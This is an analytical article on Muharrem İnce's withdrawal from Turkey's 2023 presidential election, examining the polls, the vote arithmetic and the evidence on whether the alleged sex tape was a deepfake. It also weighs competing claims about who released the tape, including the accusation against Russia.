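# Muharrem İnce's withdrawal from Turkey's 2023 presidential election and the alleged deepfake

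## Who was Muharrem İnce, and why did he leave the race three days before the vote?

Muharrem İnce is a Turkish politician who ran for president in 2018 and 2023. On 11 May 2023, three days before Turkey voted, he told reporters outside his party's headquarters in Ankara that he was leaving the race. He complained of 45 days of slander, including a purported sex tape on Twitter. He called the tape fake, and its authenticity remains unverified. Hours later Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, the opposition's main candidate, accused Russia of planting deepfakes in the campaign. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had shown a rally crowd a doctored video that linked Kılıçdaroğlu to an armed Kurdish group.

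### The contest and the spoiler charge

Turkey elects its president in up to two rounds. A candidate who takes more than half of the valid votes in the first round wins outright. Otherwise, the two leading candidates meet in a runoff two weeks later, which in 2023 meant 28 May. The winner would hold concentrated executive power, because a 2017 referendum had replaced the parliamentary system with a presidential one, according to *A snapshot of Turkey's information environment prior to the presidential election* by DFRLab, a research group that monitors online disinformation.

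Erdoğan, who leads the Justice and Development Party (AKP), had governed for two decades. Six opposition parties formed the Nation Alliance against him and in early March 2023 chose as their candidate Kılıçdaroğlu, leader of the Republican People's Party (CHP), the largest of the six. Sinan Oğan stood for the ATA Alliance, a far-right bloc. İnce, leader of the small centre-left Homeland Party, stood after about 115,000 citizens signed for his candidacy, more than the 100,000 required.

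İnce had spent most of his career in the CHP. A former physics teacher and headteacher, he sat in parliament for the province of Yalova from 2002 to 2018 and twice challenged Kılıçdaroğlu for the party leadership, losing both times. The CHP still made him its presidential candidate in 2018. He received 30.6% of the vote, and Erdoğan won outright with just over 52%. İnce's standing fell almost at once. According to Nermin Pınar Erdoğan's 2023 article for the news site Yetkin Report, *Turkish presidential candidate İnce withdraws from election*, he disappeared from public view on election night amid talk of irregularities, and his supporters then learned that he had sent a text message saying "the guy has won".

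İnce came to blame his own party for the defeat, and in August 2020 he alleged that CHP officials had undermined his campaign. *Main opposition CHP refutes former presidential candidate İnce's allegations targeting party*, published by Duvar English, reported the party's reply that it had put 82 million lira into the campaign and had done all it could to protect the ballot boxes. İnce resigned in February 2021 and founded the Homeland Party that May. He presented it as a third way between the AKP and the CHP, and argued that he was attracting AKP voters alienated by the economic crisis. He also found an audience among first-time voters on TikTok, although Nermin Pınar Erdoğan noted signs of bot activity among the Twitter accounts that promoted him.

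Most of the opposition saw İnce as a spoiler. He could have kept Kılıçdaroğlu below 50% on 14 May and so forced a runoff, giving Erdoğan two more weeks to campaign from office. Splitting the opposition vote would not by itself have made Erdoğan president, because under the two-round system the winner needed more than half of the votes. Some critics also accused İnce of taking AKP money to force a runoff, which he denied.

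### Deepfake, cheapfake and montage

People often used the word "deepfake" loosely in accounts of this campaign. A deepfake is video, audio or an image in which machine learning has generated or replaced a person's face, body or voice. For example, someone might train a program on photographs of a politician and use it to put the politician's face on an actor, so that the face moves as the actor speaks.

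A cheapfake is deceptive media made with ordinary editing, such as cutting, splicing or relabelling, and without machine learning. Yılmaz (2023), in *The State of Information Disorder*, a report for the Turkish fact-checking organisation Teyit, gives the example of a manipulated picture that placed Kılıçdaroğlu beside the cleric Fethullah Gülen, whom Turkey blames for the 2016 coup attempt. Teyit's staff encountered cheapfakes like this during the campaign, rather than deepfakes.

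Montage, *montaj* in Turkish, is the everyday word for edited or composited footage and photographs, whether made with scissors, an image editor or an AI program. İnce complained that someone had "montaged my head" onto another image, as Duvar English translated it in *İnce withdraws from presidential race three days left to elections*. The word did not specify how the person had done it.

### Forty-five days of pressure

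Forty-five days before the press conference was 27 March, the last day candidates could collect signatures, so by İnce's own count the slander began as soon as his candidacy was certain.

Much of the material was demonstrably false. Teyit judged that a receipt supposedly showing a 10 million lira transfer to İnce from Maksut Serim, an AKP member, was fabricated. Its article on the receipt drew almost 35,000 views, the sixth most among its fact-checks of election claims on social media. People also set up Twitter accounts in the names of Homeland Party politicians and used them to announce resignations, usually claiming that the party had strayed from its purpose. Yılmaz records four such accounts appearing on a single day.

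A rumour about a car circulated alongside the receipt. CIMPLE Explorer (2023), a database of fact-checks, lists a tweet of 6 April alleging that İnce had bought his wife a Range Rover worth 10 million lira. The Turkish fact-checkers at Doğruluk Payı investigated the claim, and the database rates it not credible. This is probably what İnce meant by "non-existent jeeps". At the end of April, another user posted a video that supposedly showed him promising at a rally in Balıkesir to support Erdoğan. Teyit found the clip manipulated and misleading. Almost every item suggested that İnce was secretly working for the president.

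But some of the pressure was real. Commentators on television and ordinary users online urged him to stand down. Duvar English reported that several of his parliamentary candidates and provincial officials really had resigned or withdrawn to back Kılıçdaroğlu. A reader who saw a fake resignation notice in April had good reason to find it plausible.

His support fell over the same weeks. Nermin Pınar Erdoğan wrote that it peaked at about 10% after the president announced the election date, then declined steadily and sharply once the Nation Alliance named Kılıçdaroğlu. An AFP report, which The Peninsula carried as *Erdogan contender drops out in Turkiye's pre-election shock* (2023), put the peak at nearly 15% and his latest ratings at between 2% and 4%. His support clearly fell, but neither account names the poll behind its peak figure, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

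The best figure for the end of the campaign comes from the pollster Konda, which interviewed 3,480 people face to face on 6 and 7 May. bne IntelliNews reported in *Big election blow for Erdogan as third candidate Ince abruptly exits contest* (2023) that Konda had Kılıçdaroğlu at 49.3%, Erdoğan at 43.7%, Oğan at 4.8% and İnce at 2.2%. Konda's stated margin of error, 2.2 points at 99% confidence, applies to a candidate near 50%. For one near 2%, the margin is closer to 0.6 of a point. By early May, İnce had lost at least three quarters of his peak support, whichever estimate of the peak is used.

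### The reasons he gave

İnce spoke at 2 p.m., while supporters chanted at him not to give up. He said he had seen nothing like the past 45 days in 45 years of politics, and listed forged receipts and images. He attributed the images to the Gülen movement, the followers of Fethullah Gülen, and said other people had shared them only because they opposed him.

İnce was as angry at the authorities as at the forgers. He said the police had not found the culprits, prosecutors had not done their duty and journalists had not reported the matter. In the fuller version of his remarks that Evrensel published in *Turkey elections*, he added that the journalists who did cover it wrote as if they were the forgers' partners. He also said the Turkish state had been unable to protect a presidential candidate's reputation. Ankara's chief prosecutor opened an investigation into the tape only on the day İnce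 quit, according to Hürriyet Daily News in *Homeland Party leader İnce withdraws from presidential race*.

İnce also withdrew because he did not want to give the main opposition an excuse for losing. "If they lose the election, they will put the blame on me," he said. He conceded that his attempt at a third way had failed, endorsed nobody, and asked every household to give one vote to the Homeland Party in the parliamentary election, held the same day as the presidential vote.

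İnce also used his withdrawal to answer the bribery charge. According to bianet's report, he said his accusers had claimed that he could not withdraw because the presidential palace had paid him to stay in the race. Withdrawing did not prove that he had never taken money, but it ended the candidacy he was allegedly paid to continue, and it required no documents or investigation.

### How much the tape explains

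People at the time disagreed about why İnce withdrew. Kemal Özkiraz, head of the polling company Avrasya, told bianet that İnce left because he saw he would not get the vote he had expected. Özkiraz put his support at around 1%. Nermin Pınar Erdoğan reported a combination of falling support and pressure from very recent allegations about corruption and the tape. According to DFRLab, İnce himself said his support had fallen after the tape came out.

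That last claim does not fit the dates well. Konda finished its interviews on 7 May, and Kılıçdaroğlu telephoned İnce about the tape late on 10 May. Even if some of the images were circulating before the interviews, İnce's decline had begun two months earlier, when the opposition united behind Kılıçdaroğlu and many voters who wanted Erdoğan gone no longer saw a use for a second candidate. The wider smear campaign overlapped with the decline and may have deepened it, but nobody has measured by how much.

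The tape explains the date of his withdrawal much better. İnce had stayed in the race through the receipt, the car, the fake accounts and weeks of dismal polling, then left within a day of Kılıçdaroğlu's call. The tape is the obvious candidate for what made him leave that week.

İnce may instead have withdrawn to avoid being blamed for denying Kılıçdaroğlu an outright win. Konda's poll, published on the morning of 11 May, put Kılıçdaroğlu 0.7 points short of that win and İnce at 2.2%, so the opposition would predictably have blamed İnce if Kılıçdaroğlu finished on 49%. İnce did not cite the poll in his reported remarks, and he may have decided before he saw it. Still, his stated fear of blame closely matches its figures, and earlier polls had shown much the same.

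İnce most likely withdrew because the polls had left him very little to lose and the tape made it harder to stay in the race for even three more days. Without the tape, he might well have stayed in until the vote on 14 May, and with 15% in the polls he would have had a strong reason to stay despite it. This is an inference from timing, since İnce has not publicly ranked his motives beyond what he said in the speech.

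### A withdrawal without legal effect

İnce's withdrawal had almost no legal effect. Under Article 12 of the Presidential Election Law, No. 6271, the final list of candidates does not have to change if a candidate leaves the race between its publication and 5 p.m. on voting day. Mehmet Hamdi Yakupoğlu, who represented the CHP at the Supreme Electoral Council, told bianet that the provision covers both resignation and death, that the question had never come up before, and that İnce's announcement had political but not legal consequences.

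By then, the authorities had printed and distributed the ballot papers, and some 1.7 million citizens abroad had voted over the preceding two weeks. İnce's name stayed on the ballot, and votes for him remained valid. Nermin Pınar Erdoğan explained that if he had finished in the top two, the third-placed candidate would have replaced him in the runoff.

Votes for İnce were still valid and counted towards the total, of which the winner needed more than half. Each person who voted for him out of loyalty, or who had voted before he quit, therefore made an outright win slightly harder for both leading candidates. Some of his young supporters told Yetkin Report that they would still vote for him or stay at home, and predicted that his exit would let Erdoğan win in the first round.

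Most observers expected İnce's withdrawal to help Kılıçdaroğlu. Istanbul's main share index jumped after the news because investors hoped Kılıçdaroğlu would win and restore orthodox economic policy. Kılıçdaroğlu invited İnce to set old resentments aside and join him. Erdoğan said he was sad and wished İnce had stayed in the race.

### What his exit could have changed

The official first-round results, as Daily Sabah gave them in *Türkiye's top election authority announces official election results* (2023), differed sharply from Konda's poll.

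| Candidate | Konda, 6–7 May (%) | Official result, 14 May (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdoğan | 43.7 | 49.52 | +5.8 |
| Kılıçdaroğlu | 49.3 | 44.88 | −4.4 |
| Oğan | 4.8 | 5.17 | +0.4 |
| İnce | 2.2 | 0.43 | −1.8 |

Erdoğan received 27.13 million votes (49.52%), according to Selangor Journal's *official results of turkiyes presidential election released on official gazette* (2023). That implies about 54.8 million valid votes, roughly 235,000 of them for İnce.

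Those remaining votes could not have given either candidate a majority. If all of them had gone to Kılıçdaroğlu, he would have reached 45.31%, while Erdoğan would have reached 49.95% with all of them, still about 30,000 votes short of a majority. If the authorities had ruled them invalid, the smaller total would have raised Erdoğan's share only to 49.73%.

The voters who did desert İnce are harder to trace. If Konda was right that he had 2.2% support, they made up about 1.8% of those who voted. The pollster Metropoll had asked his supporters which candidate they would switch to, but the press published two versions of the results. AFP reported 30.5% for Kılıçdaroğlu and 23.4% for Erdoğan, whereas DW, in *Turkey election candidate drops out, putting Erdogan at risk* (2023), reported 49% and 22%. Either version can be used to estimate roughly what the result would have been if İnce had stayed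 in and kept his 2.2%, by taking the deserters' votes back from the two leading candidates in those proportions.

| Case | Erdoğan (%) | Kılıçdaroğlu (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Official result | 49.52 | 44.88 |
| İnce stays, AFP's version of the split | 49.1 | 44.3 |
| İnce stays, DW's version of the split | 49.1 | 44.0 |

The estimate assumes that the remaining voters who deserted İnce went to Oğan. If they stayed at home instead, the figures fall by less than half a point. Under either assumption, Kılıçdaroğlu gained between 0.1 and 0.5 points more than Erdoğan from the withdrawal, and the election goes to a runoff in every case. The conclusion that there would be a runoff doesn't depend on Metropoll either, because Kılıçdaroğlu finished 5.12 points short of 50% and would have needed more than nine in ten of all Oğan and İnce voters to close that gap.

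The argument that İnce's couple of points were keeping the opposition from victory, which had weighed on him for weeks, rested on polls that overstated Kılıçdaroğlu's support by more than four points. İnce's supporters had predicted an outright win for Erdoğan, which was also wrong but closer to the truth, since he fell short by less than half a point. These figures don't show whether the week's events affected people who had never meant to vote for İnce, for instance by disgusting some so much that they stayed home. No public poll isolates that effect.

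Erdoğan won the runoff on 28 May by 52.18% to 47.82%. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *İnce returns to CHP after over four-year departure* that İnce rejoined the CHP on 24 June 2025 at the invitation of its then leader, Özgür Özel, and told the party's deputies that he came with neither arrogance nor regret.

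## Was the footage of İnce a deepfake?

Nobody has publicly established whether the purported tape was a deepfake. İnce called it a forgery, but his description fits ordinary image editing at least as well as AI. No one appears to have published a forensic test, source clip or expert report that would show whether it was forged.

### What circulated

News outlets described the material inconsistently. DFRLab wrote that a Twitter account had posted "alleged sex tapes", in the plural. Turkish Minute's *Court rejects indictment on 'sex tape' scandal* referred to images purported to be a sex tape, and İnce spoke of an image. On the day he quit, Proto Thema's *Turkish elections Ince withdraws after sex video rumors a boost for Kilicdaroglu* (2023) reported threats on Twitter to publish a video of him, so some of the material may have been threatened but not yet published when he left the race.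 The Twitter account also promised tapes of other politicians, including some aligned with the AKP.

There may have been audio as well. The Guardian's *Turkish presidential candidate quits race after release of alleged sex tape* (2023) quoted İnce denying that any such "sound recording" existed. His denial suggests that someone had posted a recording or threatened to, but the article did not describe one.

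If the material was faked, AI is more likely to have been used for video than for stills. Anyone who can use an image editor can paste a head onto a body in a photograph, so if only stills circulated, there is little reason to suspect AI. One minute of video at 25 frames a second has 1,500 frames, and the forger has to make the head follow the body through all of them. Face-swapping programs automate that work. A long, clear video in which the face turned and moved would be much harder to explain as ordinary editing.

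### Four explanations

| Explanation | What someone would have done | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| AI face replacement | Used a program to put İnce's face on another person in existing footage | The source footage with a different face, plus traces of AI generation |
| Ordinary compositing | Pasted İnce's head onto another person's body with editing software | The source image with a different head, plus signs of manual editing |
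| Lookalike or mislabelled clip | Posted unaltered footage of someone else under İnce's name | The same footage, published earlier and showing another man |
| Authentic footage | Recorded İnce, perhaps secretly, and released the result | The original file, with an intact recording history and a reliable identification |

Different items could also have different explanations, for instance a mislabelled photograph posted beside a forged recording.

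İnce's remarks, if true, mean the footage was not authentic, but they don't establish that it was a deepfake. In Duvar English's version, he said someone had "montaged" his head onto an image from an Israeli porn site. This most plainly describes ordinary compositing, although a person might describe an AI face swap the same way. Bianet's *Breakaway candidate Muharrem İnce announces withdrawal from presidential race* had a shorter version: "They take it from a porn site and share it." On its own, that could mean the footage simply showed someone else.

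None of these three outlets quoted İnce using the word "deepfake", though the Guardian used it when paraphrasing him. He may have said it elsewhere, but the quoted remarks, even if true, don't show that anyone used AI.

He also told reporters that if such images of him existed, they were "taken secretly in the past", then immediately denied having any such image. That denial counts against reading the "if" as a hedge, and he could have meant simply that whoever secretly filmed him had wronged him, even if the footage was real.

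Turkish politicians used İnce's word, "montage", that same month for the rally video, which simply joined two existing clips. In a tweet reproduced by Turkish Minute, the opposition politician Ekrem İmamoğlu used the word *montaj* when he accused Erdoğan of admitting on live television that the video was fake. Kılıçdaroğlu listed montages and deepfakes separately in the message quoted by Duvar English's *Kılıçdaroğlu says Russia behind sex tape scandal concerning İnce*, so he evidently did not think the words meant the same thing.

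### The missing test

Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, considered testing the tape. Its newsletter from the week after the first round, *Deepfakes Roil Turkey Election, Deepfake Legislation in Minnesota, ChatGPT User Arrested*, said its staff could not scan the video because they lacked direct access to it and explicit research approval from İnce and his campaign. The newsletter still called the tape one of two "deepfake related scandals" and described the events in Turkey as the highest-profile use of deepfakes in an election to date.

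The criminal case has not publicly established whether the footage was a deepfake. Turkish Minute listed document forgery and invasion of privacy among the offences that prosecutors investigated. Forgery would fit a fabricated tape, but it may refer to the fake bank receipt, and invasion of privacy could apply to a real recording. The article mentions no expert examination of the footage, though the unpublished case file may contain an expert report. The court's reported reasons for rejecting the indictment concerned the defendants' alleged links to terrorism and to each other, not whether the tape was real.

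There is much better evidence that a different video from the same campaign was faked. It appeared to show Kılıçdaroğlu giving a speech in fluent English. Euronews (2023) reported that Teyit revealed it was fake two days later, and that the Twitter user who first posted it, to 11 followers, said he had created Kılıçdaroğlu's voice with AI. He had originally attached a disclaimer. There was also a real speech to compare the video with. Nobody has publicly produced equivalent evidence for the İnce tape.

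### How an examiner could tell

İnce's claim about the Israeli site is unusually easy to check in principle. An examiner would first look for the source. Poynter (2023), a journalism institute, says the usual method is to upload screenshots of the video to Google Images or TinEye, which may find earlier copies. If the search found an older clip with the same room, body and movements but a different face, that would prove that someone had replaced the face, without the need for a deepfake detector. If the older clip matched the tape completely, including the face, and the man was identifiable as someone else, the tape was mislabelled.

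Failing to find a match would prove much less than finding one, because search engines do not index every frame of every video, adult sites delete clips, and a forger can crop or mirror the picture to defeat a search. Even a match would not show whether the face was pasted by hand or generated by AI, because either kind of fake could be made from the same source clip. To tell which, the examiner would have to study how the face changes from frame to frame, for example whether its edge flickers when the head turns.

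The next step would be to obtain the original file. Every camera sensor leaves a faint pattern of noise in its pictures, and an inserted face may lack it or carry a different one. The file may also record the device, the time and any editing software. Social media platforms remove much of this information and compress the video again, which blurs the noise. A screen recording of a repost loses even more. Police who seized the device that made or first uploaded the video would have far better evidence than anyone working from copies on Twitter.

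An automated deepfake detector is a program trained on real and fake examples to score how likely a new clip is to be fake. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested such programs on material that people had encountered online in 2024, including 45 hours of video. On a standard measure of how well a program separates fakes from real material, the scores of leading open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images compared with earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts.

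Suppose, for illustration, that a detector flags 80% of deepfakes and wrongly flags 20% of other clips. After a positive result, someone who had thought a deepfake as likely as not would put the chance at 80%. Someone who had started at 25%, because there are three other explanations, would put it at only 57%. The error rates could easily be worse on heavily compressed footage.

A negative result would not show that the man in the footage was İnce, because a detector built to find AI-generated faces could correctly find none in an ordinary composite or a clip of a lookalike. Examiners would still have to compare stable features, such as the man's ears, with reliable photographs of İnce, and they would need sharp enough footage to do so.

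A detector built in 2026 would have one advantage with this tape, because it could be trained on many examples of output from the face-swapping programs available in May 2023. But no detector can recover detail that repeated compression has destroyed.

### From allegation to fact

İnce's account changed as journalists retold it. In Duvar English's translation, he said someone had put his head on an image, which suggests a montage. The Guardian wrote that he called the tape a deepfake made with footage from the site, and Wired's *Deepfakes, Cheapfakes, and Twitter Censorship Mar Turkey's Elections* (2023) wrote that it used his face and footage, which suggests a deepfake. Translation may explain part of the change, because the Turkish word *görüntü* can mean either an image or footage. But it doesn't explain Wired's report that İnce had accused Russia on Twitter. DFRLab and Duvar English attribute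 that accusation to Kılıçdaroğlu, and İnce had blamed the Gülen movement.

All three outlets attributed the claim to İnce, but some headlines did not. On 12 May the technology site Fudzilla ran a story under the headline *DeepFake used to kill off Turkish presidential candidate's campaign* (2023), although the article itself reported only that İnce claimed the tape was a deepfake. The Telegraph's headline referred to "the Turkish deepfake porn video". On 15 May Fortune published Meyer (2023), *Turkey's deepfake-influenced election spells trouble*. Meyer's text was more careful than the headline. He wrote of an "alleged İnce deepfake" and made clear that the claim about the technology was İnce's.

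Before the runoff, Al-Monitor's *Turkey Elections* (2023) went further, reporting that an explicit recording "was quickly shown to be a fake". It did not say who had shown this or how, and the only support in the sentence is İnce's own remark about the porn site. On 7 June, after the runoff, DFRLab still described the tape's authenticity as unverified. DFRLab's description is more reliable, since nobody has pointed to the demonstration that Al-Monitor mentioned. Turkish Minute called the tape both "fake" and "allegedly fake" in the same article.

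The journalist Jon Allsop was more careful than some others at the time. In CJR's *Q&A* (2023), published on 17 May, he wrote of a tape "purporting to feature" İnce and attributed the word "deepfake" to İnce.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, describes the case inconsistently. The title of its current entry, *Incident 544*, begins "Alleged Use of Purportedly AI-Generated and Manipulated Media", and the description refers to a "purported sex tape". What is apparently an earlier version was titled more bluntly, "Deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation in the 2023 presidential elections of Turkey". But an automated classification on the current page still gives "AI" as the main cause of the risk, and the entry names "unknown deepfake technology developers" among the alleged developers. A researcher who used those fields to count AI incidents would include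 the İnce tape without any evidence that AI was involved.

The entry also collects 22 press reports, 16 of which have "deepfake" or a variant of it in the headline. They are not a fair sample of the coverage, because people submit reports to the database for mentioning AI, but they are what a reader who starts there will see. One headline calls Erdoğan's rally video a deepfake, although DFRLab described the video as two unrelated clips edited together.

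### The liar's dividend

If people can fake footage convincingly, a guilty person can dismiss real footage as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes* (2019). Reality Defender's newsletter alluded to a recent example involving Elon Musk. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers had argued that recordings of Musk's remarks about the company's driver-assistance system might be deepfakes.

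In *The Liar's Dividend*, published online by the American Political Science Review in 2024, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether such claims work. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned from text or video about a real scandal involving a politician, and the researchers varied the politician's hypothetical response. In some versions, the politician called the story misinformation and stressed how hard it is to know what is true. In others, the politician made the same charge to rally supporters against opponents. Comparison groups saw another response, such as an apology, or none.

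When participants had read about the scandal, falsely calling the story misinformation raised support for the politician and worked better than silence or an apology. The effect appeared across party groups. The false claims were largely ineffective when participants had seen video. People, or at least the Americans in these experiments, seem to trust what they see more than a politician's denial.

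Public warnings about deepfakes may make such denials more persuasive. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two survey experiments in which warnings did not help people spot manipulated videos but made them more likely to think real videos were fake. Turkish voters had received similar warnings. The CHP warned about deepfakes 12 days before the election, according to an Al-Monitor report listed by the AI Incident Database. The public therefore already knew of deepfakes as a possible explanation when the tape appeared, whether or not that explanation was correct.

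The liar's dividend is a poor fit for İnce's case because the term applies only to authentic material, and nobody has shown that the footage was authentic. His denial may still have gained him some support. In the experiments, denials worked best against written reports and mostly failed against video. Many voters probably knew of the tape only from written reports, since news outlets do not usually publish explicit images, so the denial may have helped him with them. It would probably have helped less with voters who saw a video on Twitter.

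Schiff and colleagues measured support for the politician, but İnce denied the tape and withdrew in the same speech, so no poll could record how voters responded to the denial alone. If he had expected the denial to restore his support, he would have had a reason to stay in the race. He may have cared more about his reputation than about votes, and a denial could have protected his reputation. But a truthful denial would protect it too, so his later return to the CHP is not evidence of whether the denial was true or false.

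Suspicion of false denials can also hurt a candidate who is telling the truth. Reality Defender reported that critics called the leak a stunt to distract from İnce's poor polling. The original clip from the Israeli site would have been a strong answer to them, but İnce may have known of it only second-hand.

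## Who released the material, and was Russia involved?

Nobody has publicly established who released the purported tape. It appeared on a Twitter account, @ali_yesilda, that impersonated someone else. İnce blamed the Gülen movement, Kılıçdaroğlu blamed Russia, and the exiled journalist Cevheri Güven blamed Erdoğan's administration. None of them appears to have published evidence linking the party he accused to the account.

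### The account and its earlier names

Ali Yeşildağ is a former ally of Erdoğan, from the family that owns the media group Türk Medya. Days before the election he accused the president of corruption in videos that Güven, who lives in Germany, published on YouTube. According to DFRLab, the operator of @ali_yesilda first reposted those authentic videos, which made the account look like Yeşildağ's own, and then posted the material about İnce. Yeşildağ repeatedly denied having any social media account.

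Tuğrulcan Elmas, a researcher of social media manipulation, looked into the account's past. Twitter gives each account a number that stays the same even if the owner changes the display name or handle. Researchers collect this number with each tweet, so anyone with an archive of old tweets can search for it and see which names the account had at the time.

Elmas found that the account had changed its name several times. Whoever ran it under those names had called journalists "traitors" and spread false information about wildfires in Turkey. The Turkish fact-checkers at Malumatfuruş had come across the same account in 2022, when someone was using it to impersonate a poet.

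Researchers call this practice misleading repurposing. *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter* (2020) defines it as a substantial change to an account that makes its original identity hard to infer. An account that goes from posing as a poet to posing as a political insider qualifies, but Elon Musk's change of name to "Lorde Edge" does not, because it was closer to a joke.

This history makes Yeşildağ's denial more credible, since somebody was using the account to impersonate a different man the year before. But it does not show that the same person ran the account throughout. People sell and steal old accounts, which look more trustworthy than new ones because they already have followers and years of posts. If whoever posted the tape had only recently acquired the account, the earlier attacks on journalists would not indicate that person's politics.

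### The Gülen movement

Turkish Minute explained that İnce connected the Gülen movement to the tape because it had appeared on an account in Yeşildağ's name, and Yeşildağ had made his allegations through Güven. Prosecutors later charged Güven with leading an illegal organisation. But the account almost certainly did not belong to Yeşildağ, and anyone could have copied his videos from YouTube, so the name is weak evidence of who was behind the tape.

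The accusation had a precedent. In May 2010, somebody leaked a secretly filmed tape of Deniz Baykal, then leader of the CHP, who resigned and was succeeded by Kılıçdaroğlu. Investigators reached no conclusion until 2016, the year of the coup attempt. Prosecutors eventually charged 171 people, including Fethullah Gülen, and the Ankara 14th High Criminal Court accepted the indictment, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ankara court accepts indictment over opposition tape scandal*. The prosecutors alleged that the suspects had planted audio and video recorders at 12 addresses to spy on 24 people, and that 164 of the suspects worked in police intelligence.

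Even if the prosecutors were right about Baykal, his case is an imperfect precedent for İnce's. The operation they described required hidden recorders and a network of police officers. A similar network would have been much harder to run by 2023, because the government had spent almost seven years purging suspected Gülenists from state institutions. Forging an image in the way İnce alleged would not have required such a network. The precedent would fit better if the footage were authentic and secretly filmed, which İnce denies.

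Erdoğan used the same precedent against Kılıçdaroğlu. In remarks reported in Duvar English's *Erdoğan targets Kılıçdaroğlu over İnce’s withdrawal from presidential candidacy*, he said that those who had once won a party leadership with a tape were now pursuing the presidency in the same way, and that "FETÖ methods" were back. Kılıçdaroğlu did become party leader after one tape and lose a rival after a second, but the fact that he benefited is not evidence that he arranged the leaks.

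### Russia

Kılıçdaroğlu began warning about fakes before the tape appeared, but at first he accused the Turkish government of planning them. On 1 May he tweeted a "last warning" to Fahrettin Altun, who ran the presidency's Communications Directorate, and three of Altun's staff. He said that the dark web groups they were trying to make a deal with would hand the four of them over to foreign intelligence, and that "playing Cambridge Analytica" was beyond them. Cambridge Analytica was a British consultancy that used millions of Facebook users' data in political campaigns.

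The next day, Özgür Özel, then a deputy chairman of the CHP, said the party had received a tip about deepfake audio that officials were discussing with people on the dark web, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkey’s opposition warns against deepfakes ahead of fateful elections* (2023). In a television interview on 4 May, Kılıçdaroğlu added that "they" had made agreements with foreign hackers and paid in bitcoin, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kilicdaroglu warns of armed elements and deepfake videos* (2023). Turkish Minute (2023) identified "they" as the AKP. Altun called the accusations slander.

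Nobody named Russia in these reported warnings. CHP sources told the BBC's Turkish service, whose report Turkish Minute summarised, that they expected fake videos and images of Kılıçdaroğlu. They thought the AKP wanted to portray the opposition as terrorists or coup plotters to scare off religious voters who had deserted the ruling party. A sex tape of a rival candidate doesn't match that prediction, so it did little to confirm the tip.

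On the evening of 11 May, hours after İnce withdrew, Kılıçdaroğlu tweeted in Turkish and Russian, accusing "Dear Russian Friends" of being behind the "montages, conspiracies, Deep Fake content and tapes" (Novaya Gazeta Europe's translation) that had come out in Turkey the day before. He wrote that if they wanted the friendship to continue after 15 May, they should get their hands off the Turkish state.

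It is not entirely clear which material Kılıçdaroğlu meant. Reuters' *Erdogan rival accuses Russia of 'deep fake' campaign ahead of presidential vote* (2023) noted that he had not specified it. Al-Monitor (2023) took him to mean deepfakes of İnce, and the timing supports this, because Hürriyet Daily News' *Kremlin 'strongly' denies Kılıçdaroğlu's accusations of meddling in vote* dated the tape's circulation to 10 May. But the same article began by describing the deepfakes as targeting Kılıçdaroğlu. He may have had several items in mind.

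Reuters asked him for proof the next day. He replied that he would not have tweeted without concrete evidence, but he did not produce any or say what the online content was (*Erdogan rival says has evidence of Russia's online campaign*, 2023). His party had not contacted the Russian embassy. He said he had made the accusation openly so that the whole world would know that another country was interfering on behalf of "a political party", which he did not name.

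Other members of the opposition were no more specific. Erdoğan Toprak, a CHP adviser, told the newspaper Sözcü that the party was receiving reports of Russian intervention and thought "some covert moves" were under way. A senior opposition official told the journalist Ragıp Soylu anonymously that Russian companies were helping President Erdoğan's campaign in Ankara, but did not name them. Even if this was true, the companies could have worked on the campaign without being involved with the tape.

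Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov denied the accusation, saying that anyone who had given Kılıçdaroğlu such information was a liar and that Russia highly valued its relations with Turkey. His denial is weak evidence, since he would presumably have issued it even if the charge were true. Ömer Çelik, the AKP's spokesman, called on the CHP to share whatever it knew with the relevant state institutions. The CHP had just accused one of those institutions, the Communications Directorate, of commissioning fakes, which complicated a request that was reasonable on its face.

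Erdoğan sided with Moscow at a youth summit in Istanbul on 12 May. He objected to Kılıçdaroğlu's attack on Vladimir Putin and said that Turkey's ties with Russia were no less important than those with the United States, and that Turkey traded more with Russia, according to Duvar English's *Erdoğan throws support behind Russia after Kılıçdaroğlu’s claim of interference*. His interior minister, Süleyman Soylu, blamed the United States, claiming that Washington wanted İnce out because it expected a former CHP candidate's votes to return to the CHP.

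Soylu's theory had no more published evidence than Kılıçdaroğlu's, but it fit the common expectation that İnce's exit would help Kılıçdaroğlu. If Moscow wanted Erdoğan to win, driving out a candidate who was taking opposition votes would have made little sense. Russian operatives might have released the tape only to cause disorder, without expecting İnce to quit, but then almost any outcome would fit the accusation.

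DFRLab, part of the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, found no obvious links between @ali_yesilda and Russia. Its staff often investigate Russian influence campaigns, so they would have known what to look for. Their finding is some evidence against Russian involvement, though a competent intelligence service would try not to leave obvious links.

Kılıçdaroğlu had provided no evidence by 7 June 2023, when DFRLab published its study. It is unclear whether he or anyone else released any between then and 2026. Without it, the accusation depends on his word that the evidence existed.

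### The government's side

According to Turkish Minute, Elmas noted that the account had targeted members of the opposition under its earlier names, and thought that the ruling AKP might be running it. DFRLab reported his research on the account's history but did not mention this suspicion.

Elmas based his suspicion on something the account's operators had done, whereas İnce relied on a borrowed name and Kılıçdaroğlu on evidence he did not disclose. But Elmas's inference is weak in two places. It assumes that the same people still controlled the account in May 2023, and that they took orders from the party, although many people attack the opposition online simply because they dislike it.

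Güven went further and claimed that Erdoğan's administration had planned the scandal to divide the opposition. He had reasons to say so, because the Turkish authorities wanted him, prosecutors blamed him for helping to spread the tape, and he had published the Yeşildağ videos that made the false account credible. He could still be right, but his claim needs support from someone with less at stake.

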